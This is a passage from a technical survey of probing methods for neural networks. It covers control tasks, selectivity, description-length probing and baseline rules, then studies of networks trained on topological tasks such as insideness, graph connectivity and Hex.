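The comparison can also fail to show a difference because scores are already close to the maximum. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) studied OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, at several points in its training. The concepts were elements of Python, such as the `for` loop. For each element, a generator produced prompts that used it and prompts where the same word appeared elsewhere, for example in a comment or a string. A parser can check the difference, so the labels are defined by a rule. Wilam trained linear probes to distinguish the two kinds of prompt from the activation at the word, and tested them on prompts with program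 structures they had not seen.

On the untrained model, probes on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, had a median accuracy of 0.653 over 164 elements. Probes on the more numerous hidden units inside the layers had a median of 0.802, though over only 31 elements. With shuffled labels, accuracy was 0.50. So the probes scored well above chance before the model was trained, and this baseline depended on which activations they used.

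At the first trained checkpoint, after 4.19 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the median accuracy on the residual stream was already 0.998. It was 0.999 after both 84 billion and two trillion tokens. At each of these checkpoints, at least 145 of the 164 elements scored 0.99 or more. The untrained baseline shows that training mattered, but increasing the training almost 500-fold after the first checkpoint raised the median by only 0.001. Accuracy was too close to the maximum to rank the checkpoints. So were the AUROC and the results on a harder task, telling a `for` loop from the `for` inside a list expression.

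The median distance of test prompts from the probe's boundary kept changing, from 3.2 on the untrained model to 13.8, 16.5 and 14.8 at the three trained checkpoints. This distance is a more sensitive measure, although its units depend on how the probe scales its weights.

The task may have been easy, because a hash sign or quotation mark earlier in the line shows that a word is in a comment or a string. A short rule based on the preceding characters could perhaps do almost as well as the probe. For eight compound statements, the two kinds of prompt also differed in the surrounding code. For `if`, one accompanying element was 68 percentage points more common in one kind than in the other, and a probe could use that difference.

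### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with many weights can score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this ability on a task where the probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 grammatical tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help to predict these tags, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

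They probed ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word in its context. On its first layer, the results in percent were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 on the random one, so its small advantage on the real task is weak evidence that the activations encode grammar nonlinearly. Shrinking the hidden layer made the probe more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly sets some of the probe's inputs or hidden units to zero during training, did not reliably help, although it was the most common way to limit such probes.

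Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from easier access to the identity of the word.

A high control score shows that a probe could have memorised the real labels, not that it did, so a selectivity of 26 points doesn't mean that grammar accounts for 26 points of the probe's accuracy. The control score also depends on the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, though other results in the paper conflicted with this finding. The paper therefore questions the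 assumption that control accuracy comes only from the probe. Hewitt and Liang's results support this doubt, because the same linear probe reached 71.2% on random tags from the first layer but about 65% from the second.

Control tasks need some adaptation for drawings. If every drawing gets its own random label, nothing learned from one helps with another, and every probe scores 50% on new drawings. The control needs items that recur, as words do. One could make 500 base drawings, give each a random label, and produce 100 versions of each that keep the label but vary in position and stroke width. Probes would then train on some versions and be tested on others. For board positions, shuffled boards can serve a similar purpose. The split recommended earlier, which keeps all versions of a drawing in the same set, protects the real probe more directly.

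Another kind of control tests for a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tries to predict which activations from a chain of written reasoning will work when researchers copy them into another run. Activations from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives every activation from a given position the same random label, to test whether the probe can recover the position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between the activations and success. All 50 probes for the main results beat the second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other.

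The same idea works well for holes. In the collection with nine combinations, an experimenter can shuffle the hole counts among drawings with the same Euler number. A control probe can learn the link between the Euler number and the shuffled labels, so it can reach about 56%. A probe that reads the true number of holes scores 100% on the real labels. The difference of 44 points is its selectivity, which measures what it detects beyond the Euler number.

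*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the activations are equivalent controls. An untrained network is a separate control because its weights are random but its activations still depend on the drawing, which is why they retain information about pattern counts.

### Measuring how hard the probe had to work

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the message needed to send the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. The better the activations predict the labels, the shorter the message. But the receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, so the message must also include the bits the receiver needs to obtain one.

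Their online code does this by sending the labels in blocks. The sender transmits the first block without a probe, at a cost of log₂K bits for each label with *K* possible values. Both sides then train identical probes on that block and use them to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far, encode another block, and continue until all the labels have arrived. The total length is

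L = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1),

where *t₁* is the size of the first block and *pᵢ* is the probability that the probe trained on the first *i* blocks gives to all the correct labels in the next one.

Suppose probes on two layers both reach 99% accuracy on holes, and there are 10,000 labels to send. Each label takes one bit while the probe is guessing, and about 0.08 bits once the probe is well calibrated and right 99% of the time. On the first layer, the probe guesses for the first 100 examples and then reaches 99% accuracy, so the message takes roughly 100 + 800 = 900 bits. On the second layer, it guesses for the first 5,000 examples, and the message takes about 5,400 bits. Both probes end with the same accuracy, but the concept is much easier to learn from the first layer.

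Voita and Titov applied the online code to Hewitt and Liang's real and random tags, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for the real tags and 91.9% for the random ones, but the code took 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. On the input layer, where a word's vector doesn't depend on its sentence, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the code was still shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits against 302.

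A second method, the variational code, counts the precision of the probe's weights directly toward the code length. Its results were similar, at 85 and 470 kilobits on the first layer. Code lengths also stayed stable across ten probe sizes, unlike accuracy. This stability is an advantage over selectivity, which often requires tuning the probe.

Description length seems especially suitable for rule-defined concepts. A generator can supply unlimited labelled drawings, so a large enough probe may reach nearly 100% accuracy on almost any layer, and the amount of data it needed is more informative. But a short code doesn't rule out a shortcut such as the amount of ink, which is also easy to learn. Random filters would also give a short code for holes in one-piece drawings, so the code length on a trained layer still needs to be compared with the code length on an untrained one.

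### Simple or powerful probes

Hewitt and Liang warn that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a layer that keeps all the information in the input. In their view, a good probe is accurate on the real task and inaccurate on the control task, and linear probes usually come closest to this. Pimentel and colleagues reply that this criterion penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. They also point out that the best possible solution to the control task is a lookup table with no trained weights. The control task therefore tests memory, which makes it a strange way to choose a probe for grammar.

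Their positive argument rests on an inequality. Any probe gives a lower bound on the information in a layer:

I(Y; h) ≥ H(Y) − (the probe's average cross-entropy).

A more accurate probe usually has a lower cross-entropy, which brings the bound closer to the true value, so researchers should use the best probe they can train. On this view, there is no difference between the probe learning the task and the layer encoding the answer.

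Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe did better on ELMo's second layer than on its input layer, but a nonlinear probe did not. They see this as a reason to distrust the nonlinear probe. Pimentel and colleagues say the result shows only that the information is more accessible in the second layer. They say a still stronger probe would reduce the risk of misjudging what information the layer contains.

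For a rule-defined concept, the bound can show only whether a layer has lost information, for example by merging inputs with different labels.

A better reason to use linear probes than their simplicity is that each unit in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of the activations, so a single unit could read in one step any concept that a linear probe can. A probe with a hidden layer can find concepts that the network could work out with a little more processing. Neither result shows that the network reads or works out the concept, but together they give a sense of how much more processing it would need to do so.

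Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, note that there is no consensus on whether to use linear or nonlinear probes, and report both. They studied two language models reasoning through grid mazes, and probed for the move each model would choose if its reasoning stopped at that point. Chance was 25%. At positions that their method selected as promising, a linear probe scored 80% and a nonlinear one 86% for GPT-OSS-20B. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they scored 50% and 62%. We can't tell from these gaps whether the nonlinear probes decoded information in a less accessible form or computed part of the answer themselves. Measuring the same gap on an untrained copy of each model would help. Both kinds of probe did better at the selected positions than at random ones, so the main finding didn't depend on which kind was used.

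### Simple rules as competitors

None of these controls replaces trying to predict the label from something obvious. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, compared several probes with a rule based only on length. They studied wrong answers to hard mathematics problems from two sizes of the language model Qwen3. Some of these attempts began well but reached a point where the model had practically no chance of getting the correct answer. To find that point, the researchers cut each attempt off at many places, let the model continue several times from each, and checked how often it still answered correctly. The target was the step after which the success rate stayed at or below 10%.

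These steps typically come about 70% of the way through an attempt by the smaller model. The length rule multiplies the number of steps by a single fitted fraction and rounds the result. A prediction counts as correct if it falls within two steps of the target.

On 818 attempts by the smaller model, all 20 probe runs (two kinds of probe, two sets of inputs and five random seeds) scored below the length rule. The rule was right 44.6% of the time, and the probes between 32% and 38%. About two thirds of these attempts had been in the training data of one kind of probe, which should have helped it. All 20 runs also scored below the rule on problems outside that probe's training data. A third probe, trained specifically to point to the step, came much closer, scoring 46.3% against the rule's 46.9% on 2,289 new attempts, but it didn't beat the rule in any of ten runs.

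This doesn't prove that the activations lack the information. Averaging five of the pointing probes beat the length rule by 2.6 points in one version of the training, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 5.0. The labels were noisy because they came from 4 to 16 continuations at each point, and a flaw in the extraction took many activations from slightly too early in the text. Labelling with flood fill would avoid that noise but wouldn't fix the extraction flaw.

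Another comparison in the same work shows why a baseline should be as strong as possible. A probe that predicted whether the final answer was right had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A flexible classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and the position of the answer, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance to credit the activations only if the probe beat the baseline by at least 0.05, so the probe fell short. Logistic regression on the same features reached only 0.755 and 0.738, so the probe would have passed for both models against that weaker baseline.

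For holes, the simple classifier used to check the balance of the drawings can also serve as the baseline for the probe, if it also receives the Euler number and the pattern counts and can combine its inputs nonlinearly. If it matches the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the network represents anything more than those measurements.

### The noise in the correction

Subtracting a baseline has a drawback, which Braun (2026) found in *Excess Separability* when trying to detect whether a language model had seen benchmark questions during training. The method fits a probe to separate suspect questions from questions the model has supposedly never seen. If the two sets differ in topic or style, the probe can separate them without detecting any memory of the questions. Braun cites work in which a classifier separated several widely used pairs of sets without querying the model.

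Braun's protocol therefore measures how probe accuracy changes from layer to layer and subtracts the pattern expected from surface differences, estimated with a placebo comparison. It tests the remainder against results from shuffled labels, fitting a new probe for each shuffle. In simulations, keeping the same probe and only resampling the questions gave false alarms up to 9% of the time, compared with 2% for shuffling the labels and refitting the probe.

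The correction was needed because the surface pattern on real models was far from flat, and it was further from flat when the two sets differed more on the surface (a correlation of 0.87 over six comparisons). But the test had treated the correction as exact. On four comparisons with deliberately contaminated models, re-estimating the correction gave a standard deviation 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled-label results. If the two sources of error are independent, the true standard deviation of the corrected score is √(1 + 1.30²) = 1.64 to √(1 + 1.56²) = 1.85 times what the test assumed. The p-value of the one result that had looked significant rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745, and Braun drew no conclusion from it.

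Selectivity and the gain over an untrained network are both differences between two uncertain scores. If the two scores vary independently across random seeds, each with a standard deviation of 2 points, their difference has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so a 3-point gain from a single run is weak evidence of a real difference. Repeating both the experiment and the control gives a better estimate of the uncertainty. When a rule defines the concept, balancing the drawings in advance can often remove a surface difference entirely, so there is no need to estimate a correction for it.

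## What networks learn when the task itself is topological

In most of the examples so far, topology was an intermediate concept that a network might compute on the way to another answer. Researchers can also train a network to output a topological feature directly. Some tasks of this kind have a known algorithm, so a labelling rule can give the true value of every intermediate step as well as the answer. Researchers can then check whether a network that gives correct answers also follows the algorithm.

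### Two ways to tell inside from outside

Villalobos, Štih and colleagues (2021), in *Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?*, studied the task of deciding whether each pixel lies inside or outside a closed curve. Each image contains a single curve that never crosses or touches itself, with no colour or texture cues. A network can't solve this by memorising, because a 32×32 image allows more than 10⁴⁷ different curves.

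One classical method draws a straight line from the pixel to the edge of the image. The line passes from inside to outside, or back, each time it crosses the curve, and it ends outside. An odd number of crossings therefore means that the pixel is inside. The awkward cases are those where the line runs along the curve for a stretch or touches it without crossing. Villalobos and colleagues handle them by counting the columns to the right where the curve occupies both the pixel's row and the row below:

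c(i, j) = Σ X(i, v) · X(i + 1, v), summed over all columns v ≥ j,

where X is 1 on the curve and 0 elsewhere. This is like drawing the line between the two rows, where it can only meet vertical steps of the curve. A curve that passes through the row from above to below adds one to the count. If it comes up from below, runs along the row and goes back down, it adds two, which leaves the parity unchanged.

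A network can do all of this with a few layers. The unit max(0, X(i, v) + X(i + 1, v) − 1) computes each product. A filter as wide as the image can then add up the products, and so can a stack of dilated convolutions, whose filters read pixels that are spaced apart. The first dilated layer adds the products in pairs, the next adds the pairs into fours, and so on, so six layers cover a row of 42 pixels. The last two layers find the parity. For each even number 2m, three hidden units combine into

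2 max(0, c − 2m + ½) − 4 max(0, c − 2m) + 2 max(0, c − 2m − ½),

which is 1 if c = 2m and 0 for every other whole number. The sum over all *m* is 1 for an even count and 0 for an odd one.

The other method, colouring, is a flood fill that starts from the border. Mark the border pixels as outside. At each step, expand the mark to all neighbouring pixels and then erase it wherever it has landed on the curve. When nothing changes any more, the unmarked pixels off the curve are inside. A recurrent network, which applies the same layer again and again, can do this with one unit per pixel:

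h_new = σ(q(s − 5X − ½)).

Here *s* is the sum of the current values at the pixel and its four neighbours, and *q* is a large number that pushes the output of the sigmoid σ close to 0 or 1. On an empty pixel, one outside neighbour makes the bracket positive, so the pixel becomes outside. On a curve pixel, the term 5X cancels even five outside values, so the pixel stays at 0.

The two methods give the same answers but compute different intermediate values. The first produces a count of crossings, and the second produces a region that grows from the border. In principle, probes for these values could show which method a network uses.

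### Near-perfect accuracy without a general method

Villalobos and colleagues generated three families of curves in 42×42-pixel images. Polar curves are polygons drawn around a centre, with up to 24 corners in the most complex version. Spiral curves enclose a winding corridor, and Digs curves are rectangles with deep notches. Each family had 95,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and every test curve differed from every training curve in at least a quarter of its pixels. The network's answer for an image counted as correct only if it classified every pixel off the curve correctly.

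A dilated network, a two-layer recurrent network and UNet, a popular design for medical images, all scored close to 100% on new Polar images. Two other networks, one with the wide filter of the ray method built in and the other a single-layer recurrent network, did much worse even on the images they were trained on. Both can represent an exact solution, but training did not find it.

The successful networks did well on new curves from the families they were trained on but failed on other families. Training on Polar and Spiral curves together did not teach them to handle Digs. Even within the Polar family, networks trained on polygons with few corners failed on polygons with more. Prior training on photographs didn't solve the problem either. DeepLabv3+, a leading segmentation network that Villalobos and colleagues adapted to Polar and Spiral curves, got 36.58% of images right in those two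 families and 2.18% in Digs.

The dilated network seems to have relied on regularities in the curves it was trained on, which the usual test on held-out images would not have revealed. One unit in its second layer responded most strongly to parallel lines close together, and one in its sixth layer to the space at the centre of a spiral, neither of which looks like a step in counting crossings.

### Comparing hidden maps with the colouring state

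A recurrent network produces a map of the image at every step. Under the colouring method, each map should show the pixels that the outside region has reached so far. Villalobos and colleagues displayed the maps of a two-layer recurrent network they had trained on Polar and Spiral curves. The outside region spread from the border, as it should, but it also spread from the curve in both directions. The network had learned to expand the region but not to block it at the curve. Spreading from the curve cannot work in general, because the pixels immediately around a curve pixel don't show which side is outside.

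Training on small images largely solved this problem. Colouring a large image takes many steps, and recurrent networks are hard to train over many steps because the error signal must pass back through all of them. Villalobos and colleagues therefore generated a fourth family of curves from random walks, in seven sizes from 8×8 to 42×42, and tested the trained networks on full-size images from the original three families. The best training size was 18×18 for the two-layer network and 14×14 for a simpler recurrent one. At these sizes, both networks segmented at least 80% of the images correctly in every family. Training on 42×42 images gave less than 40% correct on Spiral and Digs. In the maps of the two-layer network trained on small images, the outside region grew from the border and stopped at the curve.

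This network still differed internally from the solution that Villalobos and colleagues constructed by hand. One of the internal maps in their solution is a fixed negative of the curve, but the corresponding map in the trained network changed along with the outside region. A network can evidently carry out the same routine in more than one form, so a mismatch with one construction is weak evidence that the network uses a different method.

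Villalobos and colleagues judged the maps by eye. A probe could measure how well they match flood fill, which would label each pixel 1 at step *t* if the outside region has reached it by then and 0 otherwise. The probe could rely on straight-line distance from the border as a shortcut, since the region usually reaches nearby pixels early. The test should therefore focus on pixels just inside the curve or deep in a winding corridor, where that distance doesn't match the true number of steps.

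A network can also be trained to produce the colouring state. Each step depends on six binary values (whether the curve passes through the pixel, and the current states of the pixel and its four neighbours), so there are only 64 cases to learn. The simpler recurrent network learned them without error in about 40% of attempts. It then solved more than 99% of the images in every family when applied repeatedly. This training requires someone who already knows the algorithm. It would also make a later probe for the colouring state much less interesting, because the network would have been trained to produce that state.

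### How far a transformer can see in a graph

Connectivity in a graph also has an exact solution. Let A be the matrix with A_ij = 1 if nodes *i* and *j* share an edge or are the same node, and 0 otherwise. Entry (i, j) of Aᵏ counts the walks of *k* steps from *i* to *j*, where a step may also stay in place. In the chain 1–2–3, for example, A has a 0 for the pair (1, 3), but A² has a 1, for the walk through node 2. In a graph of *n* nodes, any two connected nodes are at most n − 1 steps apart. The connectivity matrix R therefore has R_ij = 1 exactly when entry (i, j) of Aⁿ is positive.

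Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, asked when a transformer learns this method. A transformer, the design behind current language models, takes in a list of vectors, here the rows of A. Each layer uses an operation called attention, which compares every row with every other and combines those that match. Suppose each node's row marks all nodes within distance *d*. Two rows overlap if their nodes are at most 2*d* apart. Combining them adds another *d*, so one layer can extend the reach from *d* to 3*d*. The layer does this by multiplying three copies of its input, which turns A^d into A^(3d). The input covers distance 1, so *L* layers cover distance 3^L.

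Ye and colleagues proved that this limit is exact for a simplified transformer, which stores each layer's output next to the previous ones instead of adding them together. The diameter of a graph is the greatest distance between any two connected nodes. Some choice of weights solves every graph of diameter up to 3^L, but for any choice of nonnegative weights, the model fails on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1. Trained models hit the same limit, even when their weights were allowed to be negative. A two-layer model was at least 99% accurate on pairs of nodes up to distance 9, and a three-layer model on pairs up to distance 27, but neither was reliable on pairs further apart. A standard two-layer transformer was also reliable only up to distance 9.

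The rate of growth depends on the task. For depth-first search in directed graphs, *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) shows that two layers are enough for the basic search and that each additional layer doubles how far the model can look ahead before a move.

If a model computes powers of A, the limit implies that a probe should find information about pairs up to distance 3 after the first layer and up to distance 9 after the second. If a probe detected more distant connections at either layer, that would suggest that the probe or the network was using something other than powers of A.

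### The degree shortcut

Ye and colleagues trained a standard two-layer transformer to predict which pairs of nodes in a graph are connected by a path. They used a billion random graphs of 20 nodes, in which each possible edge was present with probability 0.08. The model got every pair right in almost all new graphs from the same generator. They then tested it on graphs made of either two separate chains of ten nodes or two separate cliques of ten, in which each node is joined to all others in its clique. Its accuracy fell to nearly zero. This measure is strict, since one wrong pair among 190 makes the whole graph wrong, but a two-layer model should be able to get every pair right because the ends of a ten-node chain are only nine steps apart. More layers and an extensive search over training settings didn't help.

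The problem was a shortcut based on degree, the number of edges at a node. The average degree in the training graphs is 19 × 0.08 ≈ 1.5. Nodes with much higher degrees tend to belong to the largest component, so two such nodes are usually connected. Every node in the two cliques has degree 9, so a rule based on degree wrongly treats the two cliques as connected. In the two chains, almost every node has degree 2, so the rule can't distinguish a pair in the same chain from a pair in different chains.

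The weights of the simplified transformer show how it can mix the shortcut with the proper algorithm. The numbering of the nodes is arbitrary, and Ye and colleagues proved that if a layer treats all numberings alike, each block of its weight matrix must have the form aI + bJ, where I is the identity matrix and J is the all-ones matrix. The I part compares rows node by node and so computes powers of A. The J part uses only the sum of each row, which for A is the node's degree plus one. Trained models came close to this form without being forced into it, so the relative size of the two parts measures how much a model depends on each method.

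The training graphs determine which part dominates. On a connected graph with a diameter above 3^L, the I part cannot link the most distant pairs, but the J part links them by predicting that everything is connected, so training on these graphs strengthens the J part. Disconnected graphs within the limit weaken it because its false connections raise the error. Ye and colleagues therefore removed all training graphs with a diameter above the limit. In a one-layer model, the I part then made up nearly all of the weights. A standard two-layer transformer trained on graphs of diameter at most 9 solved the two chains and also did better on the two cliques.

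One-layer models can handle distances up to 3, but models trained only on graphs with diameters of at most 2 failed to extend the method to distance 3. Including a small share of training graphs with diameters above 3 did no harm, and the simplified model still solved the two chains perfectly as long as the I part made up more than about 90% of its weights.

A narrower training set gave broader generalisation, which is a little surprising. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* likewise found that small transformers learned to search graphs when given the right training distribution. The small images in the insideness experiments may have helped for a related reason, because the network could also solve them in the number of steps it was trained to take.

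### Right at one depth, wrong at another

A model can also learn something close to the correct algorithm and still diverge from it later. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, studied a transformer that applies one attention layer repeatedly, so that it can run for more loops in testing than in training. After *t* loops, their simplified model outputs

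H_t = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) (P^(3^t) − E).

P is a rescaled version of A whose rows sum to one, E is a matrix with the same value in every entry, and γ is a learned number. If γ = 1, the model computes pure powers of P, which is the correct method. But when some information hasn't spread through the training graphs by the last loop, γ ends up slightly below 1. This shrinks the whole term that depends on the graph, including the part that is still wrong.

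The effect is hard to notice at the training depth. Suppose the factor in front of the bracket is 0.99 after three loops, where the exponent is 13. After six loops the exponent is 364 and the factor is 0.75. After eight loops the exponent is 3,280 and the factor is 0.08, so the output is almost the same for every pair of nodes, connected or not. Yang and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then fall as they added loops. Their model, trained with three loops on four-node paths, correctly labelled every pair in a graph of two 16-node paths when run with six loops. It missed connections when run with too few loops and created false ones when run with too many. Training with more loops brought γ closer to 1 and widened the useful range, as long as training converged.

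### Learning one graph by heart

In the experiments above, the model receives a new graph each time. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained each model on a single fixed directed graph. The input is just two node names, and the model must predict whether a path leads from the first to the second. Training covers most pairs, and the model has to infer the rest.

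The models reached near-perfect accuracy on two-dimensional grids, where edges lead only right or up. A model can easily do this without searching for a path if it represents each node by its two coordinates, because a path from *u* to *v* exists exactly when neither coordinate of *v* is smaller than that of *u*. Graphs made of ten separate chains were harder. Accuracy was about 60% when the graph had 50 nodes, 80% with 100, and close to 100% with 200 or more. The 60% is no better than always answering "no", because at least two thirds of the test pairs were unconnected. Making the model larger did not improve accuracy on the chains.

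Two dimensions are enough to represent separate chains, though one is too few. Roy and Saparov suggest that such chains are hard because their nodes don't fit easily into a space with few dimensions. But if every chain has *K* nodes, node *s* of chain *c* can be placed at (s + cK, s − cK). Within a chain, both coordinates grow along the path. For two nodes in different chains, the one with the larger first coordinate has the smaller second coordinate, so the rule for grids correctly gives no path. The small graphs therefore had a simple solution but provided too little evidence for the models to learn it. A 10×10 grid has 2,925 connected pairs, while ten chains of ten nodes have only 450. Roy and Saparov also point to this shortage, which would explain why longer chains helped.

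A model that compares coordinates gives correct answers about paths without representing any path. Even if the model's accuracy is perfect, a probe for the intermediate nodes of a path might fail, while a probe for the coordinates might succeed.

### Counting components and holes directly

Networks can also learn to output the Betti numbers β₀ and β₁, which are the numbers of components and holes in an image. Peek, Skerritt and Chalup (2025), in *Noise-Robust Topology Estimation of 2D Image Data*, trained a large convolutional network to do this on noisy black-and-white images. They used three datasets: artificial cell patterns with up to 50 holes (Voronoi), slices of simulated porous materials with up to 24 holes (DeePore), and electron microscopy images. The labels described each image before noise was added, so the network had to estimate how many holes the original image had.

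At the heaviest noise level, the network trained on Voronoi images miscounted the holes in new images of the same kind by 0.9 on average. A method based on persistent homology, tuned separately for each noise level, was off by 11.9. Without noise, persistent homology made no errors, while the network was off by about 0.1.

The network's average errors on clean images from two of the sets show how much its success depended on the training family.

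| Training images | Error on Voronoi holes | Error on DeePore holes |
|---|---|---|
| Voronoi | 0.10 | 17.9 |
| Voronoi, then DeePore | 18.7 | 0.27 |
| All three sets together | 0.55 | 0.28 |

An error of 17.9 on DeePore is worse than always answering 12, which would never be wrong by more than 12. Further training on DeePore fixed that error, but the network could then no longer count holes in Voronoi images. The two sets differ in both resolution and shapes, and either difference could be responsible. Peek and colleagues attribute the success under noise to contextual features, such as the typical size and surroundings of a hole. These would help the network reconstruct a damaged hole in a familiar material but could easily mislead it in an unfamiliar one. Training on all three sets at once kept the errors small on each, but this doesn't show how the network would do on a fourth.

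Yu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Euler Characteristics and Constructing Topological Structure Using Machine Learning Techniques*, took almost the opposite approach. They trained a small convolutional network on one image of a circle to predict its Euler number, also called the Euler characteristic. The network converts the image into a map with a three-dimensional unit vector **S** at every pixel. A fixed formula from the physics of magnets then computes the skyrmion number, which measures how many times the vectors cover a sphere:

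n = (1/4π) ∫ **S** · (∂**S**/∂x × ∂**S**/∂y) dx dy.

In a successful network, the vectors point one way inside the black shape and the opposite way outside, turning from one direction to the other at the edge. They cover the sphere once around the outer edge of a shape and once with the opposite sign around the edge of a hole, so the total is the Euler number. Most of this total comes from places where the edge changes direction, much as in Gray's method of counting corners.

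With 3,235 adjustable parameters, 90 of 100 training runs produced a network that was right on all ten test images. When Yu and colleagues added a term that favours physically stable patterns, all 100 runs did. Even with 104 parameters and without the extra term, 37 runs succeeded. A trained network gave the correct value of −19 for a window frame with 20 holes. Networks trained without the extra term represented the inside and outside of a shape as opposite directions, but the pair of directions varied between runs. A linear probe fitted to one network could therefore fail on another that works just as well, so each network needs its own probe.

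The network's design allows few solutions, which helps explain why it can generalise from a single image. The network computes each vector from a small neighbourhood, and the formula adds up local contributions. Such a sum is enough to give the Euler number, so training only has to find the right local contribution. The results of Minsky and Papert imply that the same design could not learn to count components alone.

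Even so, the choice of training image mattered. Five of the six images that Yu and colleagues tried led to networks that generalised. The sixth was a ring, which has an Euler number of 0. The network trained on it produced the same vector everywhere, which gives an answer of 0 for every image. Such a network would score 100% on new drawings of single rings of any size, shape or thickness without having learned anything about holes.

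## Probing for connections in Hex players and maze solvers

A network that plays the board game Hex or solves mazes has to track what is connected to what, but it learns only from game results or examples of correct paths, without labels for connections. Probes on such networks can therefore test whether training on one task makes an intermediate concept easier to read.

### Hex and the bridge

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells. Black wins by joining the top and bottom edges with an unbroken chain of black stones, and White wins by joining the left and right edges. Stones never move or leave the board. A flood fill through the black stones, starting from the top edge, determines whether Black has won. Hexagonal cells that touch always share a side, so the problem of diagonal neighbours doesn't arise.

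An opponent can easily block a chain that grows one adjacent stone at a time, so good players look for links the opponent cannot cut. The simplest is the bridge. Suppose the neighbours of the cell in row *r* and column *c* are (r, c ± 1), (r ± 1, c), (r − 1, c + 1) and (r + 1, c − 1). Black stones at (4, 4) and (5, 5) don't touch, but they share two empty neighbours, (4, 5) and (5, 4). If White plays in one of these cells, Black plays in the other and completes the link. Stones at (4, 4) and (4, 6) are just as close but share only the neighbour (4, 5), so White can block the direct link with one stone.

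Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, looked for the bridge and eight other concepts in a Hex program of the AlphaZero type, which learns by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs an estimate *v* of the final result and a probability for each move, written together as **p**. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations and produces better move probabilities, **π**. If the game ends with result *z*, training changes the network's weights θ to reduce

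(z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖².

The first term improves the prediction of the winner, the second makes the network imitate the search, and the third keeps the weights small. No term refers to bridges. The main network has eight layers of 512 units and plays on a 9×9 board. With search, it won 92% of its games as Black against MoHex, a strong Hex program. Its first layer takes the board as a plain list of cells, so the network has to learn which cells are neighbours.

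### Nine concepts and a scrambled board

Lovering and colleagues took their concepts from guides for human players. The bridge and the larger crescent, trapezoid and span are patterns of stones in the interior of the board that can be connected in several ways. An edge template guarantees a link from one stone to a side of the board. Two more concepts concern ladders, in which an attacker advances along an edge while the defender blocks every move. In a bottleneck the defender stops the attacker from breaking through, and in an escape a stone already in the ladder's path lets the attacker through. The last two are types of cell where neither player should play. A dead cell cannot affect the result whichever colour fills it, and a player can make a captured cell dead if the opponent plays in the pattern.

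For each concept, the researchers generated 2,500 boards, about 2,000 for fitting the probe and 500 for testing it. To make a positive example, they placed the pattern on an empty board and added random enemy stones. The negative examples had the same statistics, but the pattern's stones were scattered at random. They called this version long-term. In a second version, called short-term, chains linked the pattern to the edges of the board, so that using it would win the game. They then fitted a linear probe to the raw board and to every layer, at 21 checkpoints during the network's training. As with holes, a linear probe on the raw input cannot detect bridges in general, because swapping stones between two boards that each have a bridge can produce two boards without one, while the sum of the probe's scores stays the same.

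For the control task, Lovering and colleagues moved every cell to a random new position, using the same rearrangement for all boards, and ran the scrambled boards through the trained network. They then fitted new probes to predict the original labels. Scrambling loses no information, because the rearrangement is reversible, but it destroys the pattern of neighbours. Selectivity here is the probes' accuracy on real boards minus their accuracy on scrambled ones.

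This control suits a network whose first layer is fully connected. A linear probe on the raw board should score the same with or without scrambling, because the same weights, rearranged to match, give the same output. Scrambling should also make no difference on average to an untrained network, since its initial weights don't depend on where a cell is on the board. The average selectivity of an untrained copy would therefore be zero, so a clearly positive value must come from training. This would not be true of a convolutional network, whose filters combine adjacent cells even before training.

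### What the Hex probes found

Selectivity was high for the short-term concepts and slightly lower for the long-term ones. It was low for the two ladder concepts because probes detected them easily on scrambled boards as well as unscrambled ones. Lovering and colleagues suggest this is because ladders run along the edges and can appear in only a few positions. A probe can learn a few sets of cells one by one, wherever scrambling has put them.

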